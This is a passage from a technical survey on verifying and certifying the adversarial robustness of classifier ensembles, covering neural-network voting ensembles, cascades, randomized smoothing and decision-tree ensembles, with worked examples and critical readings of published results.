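Here $t_x$ is the worst expected error on image $x$. By the minimax theorem, the optimum equals the highest value that any randomized attack can achieve, however many plans it mixes. The program also returns the probabilities with which the owner should choose each classifier. In the case that could not be settled with two plans, the attacker can fool all three classifiers on three of the images and any two, but not all three, on the fourth. The program returns a probability of one third for each classifier and an optimum of $(1 + 1 + 1 + \tfrac23)/4 = 0.917$.

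No query contains more than three networks, compared with 324 in the single problem that Gurobi solved for benchmark 24. Many queries can also be skipped, because if no perturbation fools classifiers 1 and 2 together, none fools all three. A timeout no longer ruins the whole proof, since the user can treat an unanswered query as if the attack existed. This can only raise the computed value, so a verdict of robustness remains sound. An owner who already has a good guess for the odds only needs to maximize the expected error under those odds once per image. If the average of these maxima is below α, the ensemble is robust.

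The number of sets per image grows as $2^{|C|}$, from seven for three networks to 1,023 for ten, so the procedure suits the small ensembles in these experiments but would scale poorly to large ones. Each query is also at least as hard as verifying a single network.

Papers that directly extend Gross and colleagues' encodings are hard to find. *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles* cites their hardness result and both encodings, but it studies ensembles that combine their members' scores into one answer. Such an ensemble computes a fixed function of its input, so an attacker needs only one perturbation that changes the combined answer and gains nothing by randomizing.

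## Voting neural networks, checked exactly or certified with added noise

An ensemble usually reaches a joint answer by soft voting or majority voting. In soft voting, it adds or averages its members' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest combined score. In majority voting, each member chooses one class, and the ensemble picks the most frequent choice. In both cases, the property to prove is local robustness of the joint answer.

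### Merging the members into one network

A soft-voting ensemble of neural networks is itself a neural network. Its members take the same input, and a final layer adds their scores. Addition is linear, so an ensemble of ReLU networks is also a ReLU network, and a verifier for such networks can check it.

Suppose the brightness classifier that computes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is paired with one that computes $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1.3)$, and the pair answers "light" if the average of $v$ and $w$ exceeds 0.5. At $x_0 = 0.55$ with ε = 0.25, a brightness of 0.8 changes the original classifier's answer. For the pair, the solver receives both sets of ReLU constraints with the same $x$ in each and maximizes $(v+w)/2$. The maximum is 0.45, so no brightness in the range changes the pair's answer.

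Majority voting is harder to handle because each member can vote for any class, and the solver has to account for combinations of votes. With five members and ten classes, there are 100,000 combinations.

The main problem with merging is size, because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 30 ReLUs has up to $2^{30}$ cases, and five of them merged have up to $2^{150}$. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, had this problem when they merged five networks, each with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. They used Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, to check robustness around images of handwritten digits. After 24 hours, 35 per cent of the queries were still unfinished.

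### When a member fails

Merging also works when the disturbance is a faulty member of the ensemble. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács and colleagues (2025) trained networks of five designs on handwritten digits. They also trained corrupted versions on data that left out three of the ten digits, for example 0, 1 and 2. They replaced one member of a five-network ensemble with a corrupted version and used Marabou to check whether any input would make the intact and damaged ensembles give different answers.

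The query contains six networks, because the two ensembles share four members. Write $s_j$ for the intact ensemble's total score for class $j$ and $s'_j$ for the damaged one's. The ensembles disagree if

$$\bigvee_{i,j}\Bigl(\bigwedge_{k} s_i \ge s_k\Bigr) \wedge s'_i < s'_j,$$

that is, if some class $i$ wins in the intact ensemble and some class $j$ beats it in the damaged one. Marabou does not accept strict inequalities, so Kovács and colleagues required $s'_j$ to exceed $s'_i$ by at least 0.001. A verdict that no disagreement exists therefore leaves out disagreements with a smaller margin.

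There is a larger gap between this encoding and the ensembles that Kovács and colleagues tested, so the proofs are about a slightly different ensemble from the one whose accuracy the paper reports. In the tests, each network turned its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, and the ensemble averaged the probabilities. Marabou cannot encode softmax, so the proofs add the raw scores. This makes no difference for a single network, since softmax keeps the order of the classes, but it can change which class an ensemble picks. For example, if three members give two classes the scores (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 5), the raw totals are 4 and 5 and class 2 wins, but under the rule used in the tests class 1 wins with an average probability of 0.59.

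The corrupted member had little effect in the tests, lowering average accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points and changing at most 1.2 per cent of the answers. In most cases, the solver still found an input on which the two ensembles give different answers. This is expected because the query does not require the input to resemble a digit, and the inputs Marabou produced were artificial.

The few cases in which Marabou reported that the ensembles always agree are harder to believe. Two ensembles that agree on every input must have almost the same boundaries between classes, which is very unlikely when one of them contains a network trained on different data. Either the queries restricted the inputs to a region that the paper does not describe, or those verdicts are probably wrong. Kovács and colleagues found a few errors in the opposite direction, where Marabou reported a disagreement but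 the logged predictions were identical. They attribute these errors to the 0.001 tolerance.

Each query could run for up to 1,200 seconds on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Marabou could usually handle six networks with 64 ReLUs each, or 384 in total. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, apply each filter at every position in the image. The smaller of the two convolutional designs has 16 filters and 26 × 26 positions, which makes 10,816 ReLUs per network and 64,896 per query. Marabou ran out of memory on every query with convolutional networks.

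### Checking the members in pairs

Amir and colleagues check two networks at a time instead of the merged ensemble. They start from agreement points, which are images that all the available networks classify correctly. For each image, they ask whether any input within ε of it in the maximum norm makes both networks err at once. Joint queries like this mutual-error query could also replace Gross and colleagues' single large problem.

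The mutual-error score of two networks is the share of agreement points around which they have a common error. A network's uniqueness score is one minus its average mutual-error score with the other members. If a network's mutual-error scores with the four other members are 0.15, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, its uniqueness score is 0.90.

Amir and colleagues build an ensemble of five from ten trained networks. They start with any five, then repeatedly replace a member that has a low uniqueness score with the outside network that scores highest alongside the remaining four. They make each swap only if the new network scores higher than the one it replaces. Each swap lowers the total number of mutual errors, so the process has to stop.

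For the first ensemble of digit classifiers, they used 200 agreement points, all images of zeros, and six values of ε from 0.01 to 0.06. Checking all ten pairs of members at each point and each ε took 12,000 queries. A typical query took a few seconds, and about 1 per cent timed out. At ε = 0.02, the two lowest uniqueness scores among the five networks were 88.4 and 88.6 per cent. Replacing either of these two networks with a better candidate from outside the ensemble made the ensemble robust around clearly more of 200 randomly chosen test images, which included digits other than zero. As a control, they replaced the most unique members of another ensemble with a poor candidate, and robustness fell. None of these replacements changed ordinary accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The procedure also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

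Amir and colleagues also tried finding mutual errors with three ordinary attacks instead of a verifier. In 108,000 searches on the two data sets, the verifier found 49,978 mutual errors and the best attack found 27,703. On the digits alone, the best attack found a third as many as the verifier. It also understated the difference between the first two ensembles, giving average uniqueness scores of 83 and 93 per cent, compared with 55 and 77 per cent from verification.

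Gross and colleagues applied neural-network verification to ensembles two years before Amir and colleagues, who believed they were the first to do so. Jonas and Evans had also already worked on joint certification in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020).

Uniqueness scores help an owner choose members, but they do not prove that a soft-voting ensemble is robust. One member that is confidently wrong can outweigh four that are narrowly right, so the ensemble can fail even where no two members err together. For majority voting, the same queries can prove robustness, although Amir and colleagues do not use them this way. If no two of three members can err on the same perturbed input, at least two are right on every such input and the vote is correct. For five members, it is enough that no three can err together.

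### Combining certificates from separate members

Verifying each member alone and combining the certificates takes even less computation. A cascade does this by trying its members in a fixed order and returning the answer of the first one that has a robustness certificate for the given input. That member's certificate then serves as the certificate for the whole cascade. If no member has a certificate, the cascade returns the last member's answer without one. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificates are sound.

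For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line and ε = 1. Classifier 1 returns B above 0 and A below, so it has a certificate only for inputs more than 1 away from 0. Classifier 2 returns A for every input in the area and has a certificate throughout. At 0.5, classifier 1 has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to classifier 2 and returns A, certified for all inputs within 1. But at 1.2, only 0.7 away, classifier 1 has a certificate, so the cascade returns B. The cascade's output changes because the perturbation changes which classifier it uses, even though each classifier returns the same label at both inputs.

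Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack. It searches near an input for a point where the first member to have a certificate gives a different answer, or where the cascade defaults to its last member and that member is wrong. They ran it on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. One cascade for handwritten digits gave correct answers and issued certificates for 96.3 per cent of the test images at ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. The attack broke 88.7 per cent of those certificates, and the cascade stayed correct under attack on only 11.2 per cent of the images. Its best single member had valid certificates for 95.5 per cent of the images.

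The attack did much less damage on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, one cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 64.9 per cent, and its accuracy under attack was 58.2 per cent, still above the 52.7 per cent certified by its best member. Mangal and colleagues write that cascades almost always do worse under attack than their best member's certified accuracy, but their results show this in only seven of fifteen settings, all with digits. The true figures for CIFAR-10 may be lower, since a stronger attack could break more certificates. Because the attack found false certificates in all fifteen settings, no published certified accuracy for a cascade can be taken as a guarantee.

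Their remedy is a weighted vote with a stricter condition for certification. Let A be the class with the most votes. The ensemble receives a certificate only if, for every other class B,

$$\text{certified votes for A} \;>\; \text{all uncertified votes} \;+\; \text{certified votes for B}.$$

Certified members cannot change their answer within ε, so A keeps all its certified votes. At worst, every uncertified member votes for B, but the inequality ensures that B still loses. With five equal votes, three certified votes for A are enough for A to win, whatever the other two members do.

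This rule can certify more images than any single member. If three networks each have correct certificates for 50 of 100 images, and the images overlap so that two networks cover each of 75 images, the vote has certificates for all 75. Mangal and colleagues did not get such a gain from real networks. When they optimized the voting weights for Wong and colleagues' networks, one member received almost all the weight, so the vote matched the best single network in fourteen of the fifteen settings and fell below it in the other. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, which left almost no overlap in the images certified. Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks independently on all the data. These were too similar for voting to help, and an equal vote certified 95.56 per cent of the digits, compared with 95.61 per cent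 for the best member.

Certificates for single members also don't account for the main advantage of a diverse ensemble, which is that its members fail on different perturbations. Suppose an attacker can fool any one of three networks around some image, but never two with the same perturbation. No member has a certificate at that image, so the voting rule certifies nothing, but three mutual-error queries, one for each pair of networks, would prove that the majority vote is right.

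### A certified radius from noise

All these exact methods need a verifier that can handle at least one member, which rules out most networks in practical use. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to certify 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of length up to 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

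Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ answers with the class that $f$ gives most often when one adds Gaussian noise to the input $x$, that is, an independent bell-curve change with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Say that $f$ answers "cat" for a share $p > \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves $x$ by δ moves the whole cloud of copies with it, and a copy at position $z$ becomes more or less common by the factor

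$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance.

The certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same $p$, so consider the worst one. It answers "cat" exactly where the shift makes copies rarest, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share $p$ of the original copies, that boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ in the direction of δ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, so the share of "cat" falls to $\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\bigr)$. This stays above one half as long as

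$$\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A shift of 0.5 would leave "cat" with at least 61 per cent of the copies. If the runner-up class's share also has an upper bound $p_B$, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$. Setting $p_B = 1-p$ gives the simpler formula, which *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes as slightly looser.

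The length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length 55ε. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers maximum-norm perturbations only up to about 0.009.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so one runs $f$ on many noisy copies of the input and derives a lower bound on $p$ that holds with a chosen confidence. If each certificate has up to a 0.001 probability of being false, up to ten false certificates are expected among 10,000 images. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, and $R$ cannot exceed 3.81σ. The guarantee applies to $g$, not $f$, so the owner also has to classify noisy copies in daily use.

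### Why averaging can enlarge the radius

Here $f$ can be an ensemble. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that ensembles suit smoothing because averaging the models' outputs makes the result vary less from one noisy copy of the input to the next.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Call the score of the right class minus the highest other score the margin, and suppose that over the noisy copies it follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The answer is right whenever the margin is positive, so $p = \Phi(\mu/s)$ and $R = \sigma\mu/s$. Now average $k$ members whose margins have the same mean and spread, and a correlation ρ with one another. The mean is still $\mu$, but the variance drops from $s^2$ to

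$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With $\mu = s$ and σ = 0.5, one network has a radius of 0.5. Averaging five networks with ρ = 0.5 reduces the variance to 60 per cent of one network's and raises the radius to 0.65. Infinitely many such networks would reach only 0.71, so the first few provide most of the gain. Networks that all respond to noise in the same way provide no gain. If $\mu$ is negative, averaging makes the wrong answer steadier.

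In experiments by Horváth and colleagues, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5 to 21 per cent over the best member, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also reduced the number of noisy copies by a factor of up to 55 by adapting the sampling to the image when the user fixed the desired radius in advance. Yang and colleagues, however, found in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022) that standard ensembles improve certified robustness only marginally over a single model.

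### CEAR: members trained on different amounts of noise

One way to make ensemble members respond differently is to train each with a different amount of noise. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the five networks in an ensemble its own noise level between 0.5σ and 1.5σ, where σ is a base level. It also trains each network on another network's probabilities, softened to a different degree for each, instead of on the plain labels.

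They compare two ways of combining the members. A weighted vote averages the members' probabilities in proportion to each member's certified accuracy on a separate set of images. The geometric median instead picks the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' lists, so that one outlier has little influence. The baselines are a single smoothed network and SWEEN, an earlier smoothed ensemble with weighted members. For CIFAR-10, these are the percentages of images that each method classified correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$:

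| σ | $R$ | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted vote, varied noise | CEAR, geometric median, equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 76 | 77 | 76 | 79 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37 | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64 | 68 | 68 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 42 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 23 | 26 | 30 | 27 |
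| 1.0 | 1.0 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Adding more noise increases the certified radius but lowers accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) state in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii.

Since the owner can choose σ, it is most useful to compare the methods at the best σ for each. At radius 1, CEAR without varied noise then certifies 25 per cent and SWEEN 20. Sadig and colleagues highlight the weighted vote's 20 per cent at that radius with σ = 1, which beats both baselines at the same noise level, but SWEEN matches it with σ = 0.5. Varied noise helped the weighted vote at large radii but usually hurt the geometric median. The gains were larger on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. At σ = 0.125 and radius 0.3, the weighted vote with varied noise certified 26 per cent, SWEEN 18 and the single network 13.

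Sadig and colleagues also attacked the ensembles. On CIFAR-10, they report a success rate of 46 per cent against CEAR and 97 per cent against the single network. The comparison is biased in favour of ensembles, because the attack targeted one member at a time and had to transfer to the others, while the single network was attacked directly.

The zeros at σ = 0.25 and radius 1 come from the sampling limit, because 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius of 4σ at 99.9 per cent confidence. On handwritten digits, every method also dropped to zero at the same σ and radius, although some had certified 93 per cent of the images at radius 0.75. Sadig and colleagues report 5 per cent for the weighted vote on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 2, which conflicts with this limit because the radius is again 4σ. Unless they used more copies in that run, the entry is probably a mistake.

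The paper does not give the number of noisy copies used per image, but its results imply a minimum. A radius of 1.75 at σ = 0.5 requires about 13,000 copies, even at 95 per cent confidence and with the same prediction for every copy, so an ensemble of five has to run its networks about 65,000 times for one image. The paper reports running times for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of 162 seconds with the weighted vote and 33 seconds with a single network, or about 16 and 3 milliseconds per image. These can only be the times for ordinary predictions, and certification must have taken far longer.

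## Decision-tree ensembles, and trees trained to be easy to check

For tabular data, such as loan applications or records of suspected spam, many organizations use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, goes left or right, and repeats until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In a random forest with majority voting, each leaf holds a class and the trees vote. In a boosted ensemble, each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and each leaf holds a score. The ensemble adds the scores of the leaves the input reaches and picks the positive class if the total is high enough.

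### Boxes, and why the right one is hard to find

A tree's answer depends only on which side of each threshold the input lies. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, give an example with thresholds 3 and 4 on one feature and 2 and 3 on another. These thresholds split each feature into three intervals and the plane into nine rectangles, and the ensemble gives the same output everywhere within a rectangle. With more features the rectangles become boxes, but there are still finitely many, so a verifier could always get the right verdict by testing one point in each box the attacker can reach.

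The problem is the number of boxes, since twenty features with nine thresholds each make $10^{20}$. A small perturbation reaches only the boxes near $x_0$, but each feature with a threshold within range can double the number of reachable boxes.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding a box with the wrong answer is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with *or*. Each variable becomes a feature and each clause becomes a tree. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", the tree checks the three features in turn and gives a score of 1 as soon as one of them makes the clause true. If none does, the score is $-t$, where $t$ is the number of clauses. The total score is $t$ when every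 clause holds and at most $(t-1)-t = -1$ when any clause fails, so an input with a positive total satisfies the formula.

The same proof covers local robustness in the maximum norm. If every threshold is 0.5, an attacker who starts near 0.5 in every feature can reach every combination of true and false. Making any single clause true is trivial, and checking a single tree takes one traversal, but finding one input that works for all the trees together is hard.

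### Exact checkers and what they can conclude

Tree ensembles are easy to encode as an MILP. Each threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the input lies at or below it and 0 otherwise, with inequalities to keep these variables consistent, since an input below 3 is also below 4. Each leaf also gets a variable. The leaf variables of one tree add up to 1, and further inequalities allow a leaf only if the input satisfies every threshold test on the path to it. The total score is then a linear expression in the leaf variables. Kantchelian and colleagues use the solver to minimize the distance from $x_0$ to an input with a different answer. If the nearest one is at distance 0.3, the ensemble is locally robust for every ε below 0.3 and for none above it. They also give a faster algorithm that may miss the nearest input, so it can be used only as an attack.

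VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, works on regions of inputs instead. For example, two trees might test the same feature $x$. Tree A gives −1 if $x \le 3$ and 2 otherwise, and tree B gives 2 if $x \le 3.5$ and −1 otherwise. The answer is right if the sum of their outputs is positive. With $x_0 = 3.25$ and ε = 1, $x$ runs from 2.25 to 4.25.

VoTE first bounds the total over the whole range, without checking which leaves can occur together. Each tree can give −1 or 2, so the total lies between −2 and 4, which is too wide to decide whether the property holds. The procedure in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) then picks a tree, removes it from the list and splits the range along its leaves. Suppose it picks A. For $x \le 3$, A gives −1 and B gives 2, so the total is 1. For $x > 3$, A gives 2 and B gives at least −1, so the total is at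 least 1. This completes the proof without splitting the range at 3.5. In the worst case, VoTE splits along every tree and computes the exact output in each region, so the procedure is complete.

In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) extended the tool from random forests to boosted trees. They were interested in aviation software, where guidelines already describe how to use formal methods, and they suggest that trees are a better choice than neural networks when a model has to be verifiable. They also warn that large ensembles may remain too hard to verify because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

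Ranzato and Zanella's tool Silva uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. For trees, the sets are boxes. A threshold splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes, so the method loses no precision, whereas boxes only approximate a sigmoid. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes both Silva and VoTE as complete and reports that Silva is generally faster, in tests on handwritten digits with up to 150 trees of depth 10. Silva is exact for the maximum norm, because the perturbed inputs form a box. In the Manhattan or Euclidean norm, they form a diamond or a ball, and the box around it contains inputs that the attacker cannot reach, so Silva may raise false alarms.

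Approximate methods gain speed by allowing false alarms. Stopping VoTE after its first step, for example, would give an approximate method that could not prove trees A and B safe together. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues classify the 2020 methods of Wang and colleagues as approximate in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023).

Exact verification times still vary widely between models. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set, and finds that they grow exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. Calzavara and colleagues had published a training method designed to make verification fast in 2023, although the 2025 paper says nobody had designed one.

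### Keeping the thresholds apart

Trees A and B show why a verifier cannot check an ensemble one tree at a time. At $x_0 = 3.25$, an attacker can fool A by lowering $x$ to 3 and fool B by raising it above 3.5, but no value of $x$ fools both. Separate checks would find both trees vulnerable even though the ensemble is safe.

This can happen only because the thresholds 3 and 3.5 are so close that one input can lie within ε = 1 of both. If B's threshold were 6, an attacker could cross 3 only from a starting point between 2 and 4, and 6 only from one between 5 and 7. No input is in both ranges, so the attacker could never use this feature against both trees at once. Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble large-spread if the thresholds that different trees use on the same feature are always more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

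In a large-spread ensemble, a change to one feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Suppose one perturbation fools tree 1 and another fools tree 2, and each changes only the features it needs to. The two perturbations then change different features, and neither affects the input's path through the other tree. Their sum fools both trees if it stays within the budget.

The check for majority voting follows from this. For each tree $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves the input to a leaf with the wrong class. One walk through the tree finds it, because the verifier can keep track of the box that leads to each leaf and of its distance from the input. With an odd number $m$ of trees, the attacker has to fool $(m+1)/2$ of them and does best with the cheapest. The perturbations change different features, so their combined size depends only on their separate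 sizes:

$$\max_i \Delta_i \ \text{ (maximum norm)}, \qquad \sum_i \Delta_i \ \text{ (Manhattan)}, \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta_i^2} \ \text{ (Euclidean)},$$

where $i$ runs over the $(m+1)/2$ trees with the smallest $\Delta_i$. An attack exists exactly when the combined size is at most ε.

Suppose an ensemble has five trees, and the three easiest to fool require changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each to a different feature. The combined change has size 0.5 in the maximum norm, 0.71 in the Euclidean norm and 1.2 in the Manhattan norm. With ε = 1, an attack therefore exists in the first two norms, but the ensemble is robust in the Manhattan norm. Walking the trees takes time proportional to their total number of nodes $N$, and sorting the $m$ trees adds a term of order $m \log m$.

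As with Mangal and colleagues' certified votes, if a majority of the trees are robust, the vote is safe however close the thresholds are. The large-spread condition guarantees the converse in the maximum norm, so if a majority of the trees are vulnerable, an attack on the ensemble exists.

### Training such an ensemble, and what it costs

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues examined, any two trees violated the condition, because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Deciding whether a forest contains a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

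The algorithm therefore changes the trees as well as selecting them. It trains a forest several times larger than needed and starts the ensemble with one random tree from it. It repeatedly takes the remaining tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features, and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For large ensembles, the user can first divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each, since trees from different groups cannot conflict.

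In the tests, the large ensembles had 101 trees of depth up to 6. In telling the digits 2 and 6 apart at ε = 0.015 in the maximum norm, the large-spread ensemble matched the ordinary forest's accuracy of 99 per cent. It was robust on 94 per cent of the test images, while the forest was robust on somewhere between 62 and 72 per cent, a range because Silva ran out of time on some images. On other data sets, the large-spread ensemble was clearly less accurate than the forest. Its accuracy was 88 per cent instead of 98 on a malware data set at the same ε, and 85 per cent instead of 94 on Webspam, a collection of spam and ordinary web pages, at ε = 0.0006.

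CARVE, the tool that implements the new check, decided every digit in a total of 129 seconds and used 0.03 gigabytes of memory. With a limit of one minute per image, Silva took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 gigabytes, and left 190 of about 4,200 digits undecided. With ten minutes per image, it still left 166 undecided. The two tools checked different models, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of retraining and the new algorithm.

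The condition becomes harder to meet as ε grows. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, about 33 trees can share a pixel at ε = 0.015, but at most five can at ε = 0.1, the value Mangal and colleagues used to test cascades of digit classifiers. Protecting against larger perturbations therefore requires giving the trees different features or accepting a weaker model.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees are usually more accurate than a majority vote, but the attacker's choice is more complicated because each leaf moves the total by a different amount instead of just changing a vote. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2025) give each leaf within the attacker's reach a gain, which is how far it moves the total towards the wrong class, and record the size of the perturbation needed to reach it. The attacker picks at most one leaf per tree and tries to get the largest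 total gain while keeping the overall perturbation within the budget.

In the maximum norm, the sizes of the perturbations needed for different trees are not summed, so the attacker can take the best leaf within ε from every tree. The verifier adds the attacker's gains and checks whether the sum is enough to change the prediction, which takes time proportional to $N$.

Under the Manhattan norm, the perturbations needed to reach leaves in different trees share one budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and three trees each have one leaf useful to the attacker. Reaching these leaves takes perturbations of size 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, with gains of 5, 4 and 4. Taking the largest gain first uses 0.6 of the budget and leaves too little for either of the others. The best attack skips that tree and gains 8 from the other two. If the right class leads by 7, a greedy verifier would miss this attack.

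Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even for large-spread ensembles, by a reduction from subset sum. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each number becomes a tree with one threshold on its own feature. The tree for 3 gives a score of 3 if its feature exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and the other trees work the same way. Every feature starts at 1/4, and both the attacker's budget and the score needed to change the answer equal the target. Crossing the thresholds 3 and 5 takes a total change of barely more than 2.75 + 4.75 = 7.5, which is within the budget, and gives a score of 8, so the attack succeeds. In general, the starting value is small enough that the budget keeps the sum of the chosen numbers below the target plus one. The required score keeps the sum at or above the target, so an attack exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. Perdomo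 and Singer's subset-sum argument for linear classifiers lacked such an upper limit on the sum.

Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small, and the algorithm for these norms uses this. It treats the attack as a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. After scaling the costs to whole numbers, it fills in a table whose entry $M[i,q]$ is the largest gain from the first $i$ trees at a total cost of at most $q$:

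$$M[i,q] = \max\Bigl(M[i-1,q],\ \max_{j:\,c_{ij}\le q}\bigl(M[i-1,\,q-c_{ij}] + g_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $c_{ij}$ and $g_{ij}$ are the cost and gain of leaf $j$ in tree $i$. The first term leaves tree $i$ alone, and the second tries each of its leaves. A Manhattan budget of 0.15 with costs to three decimal places needs 151 columns, and every further decimal place multiplies the number by about ten. To limit the size of the table, the verifier can round the costs down and the budget up. This may cause false alarms but never hides an attack.

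The theorem also includes NP-hardness for attackers who may change a limited number of features by any amount, but this part is false unless P = NP. The table then needs at most one column for each possible number of changed features, from zero to the total number of features, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Against such an attacker, being large-spread means that no two trees share a feature, because a changed feature can cross every threshold on it.

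To train these ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. Once a tree uses a threshold, the modified program prevents later trees from using any threshold on the same feature within 2ε of it. The table gives results for the largest budget they tested in each setting. "Count" limits the number of changed features, and accuracy and robustness are percentages of test inputs.

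| Data | Norm | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread | Seconds, older tool | Seconds, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | maximum | 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47–89 | 88 | 3,448 | 4 |
| Clothing | count | 3 | 97 | 96 | 86 | 85 | 23 | 1 |
| Clothing | Manhattan | 0.15 | 97 | 96 | 72 | 66 | 39 | 4 |
| Digits | maximum | 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75–95 | 97 | 3 | 3 |
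| Digits | count | 3 | 99 | 99 | 23–65 | 96 | 23 | 1 |
| Digits | Manhattan | 0.15 | 99 | 99 | 80–88 | 84 | 46 | 4 |
| Webspam | maximum | 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61–97 | 96 | 2,142 | 4 |
| Webspam | count | 3 | 99 | 96 | unknown | 79 | 902 | 2 |
| Webspam | Manhattan | 0.004 | 99 | 96 | unknown | 89 | 424 | 5 |

The times are for 500 inputs. The older tool is Silva for the maximum norm and an MILP for the other norms. Its times are for an ordinary ensemble of the same size as the large-spread one.

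Accuracy falls by at most three percentage points, far less than with majority voting. On Webspam at ε = 0.0006, boosting raised a large-spread ensemble's accuracy from 85 to 97 per cent and its robustness from 82 to 96 per cent. Large-spread training does not always improve robustness, and it did not for the clothing images in the Manhattan norm. The new tool is also not always faster. On the digits at ε = 0.01, it took 13 seconds and Silva took 1. On clothing images, its speedup ranged from about ten times to more than four hundred times, with the largest at 125 trees.

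Some of the practical benefit probably comes from smaller models. When the attacker could change a few features, the MILP failed to finish within ten seconds on more than 90 per cent of inputs for the most accurate ordinary Webspam ensemble. In the timing test, it averaged under two seconds per input on an ordinary ensemble cut to the size of the large-spread one. The most accurate ordinary ensemble must have been much harder to verify, most likely because it was larger.

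The method also handles properties other than robustness within a norm. Calzavara and colleagues applied it to detecting spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, starting from a list of features that a spammer can change cheaply. Among other properties, they checked that changing any one of these features, by any amount, moves the score by no more than a set limit. Every test input satisfied this property, and the check took 12 seconds for about 63,000 links.

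### Counting how much of the input space is sensitive

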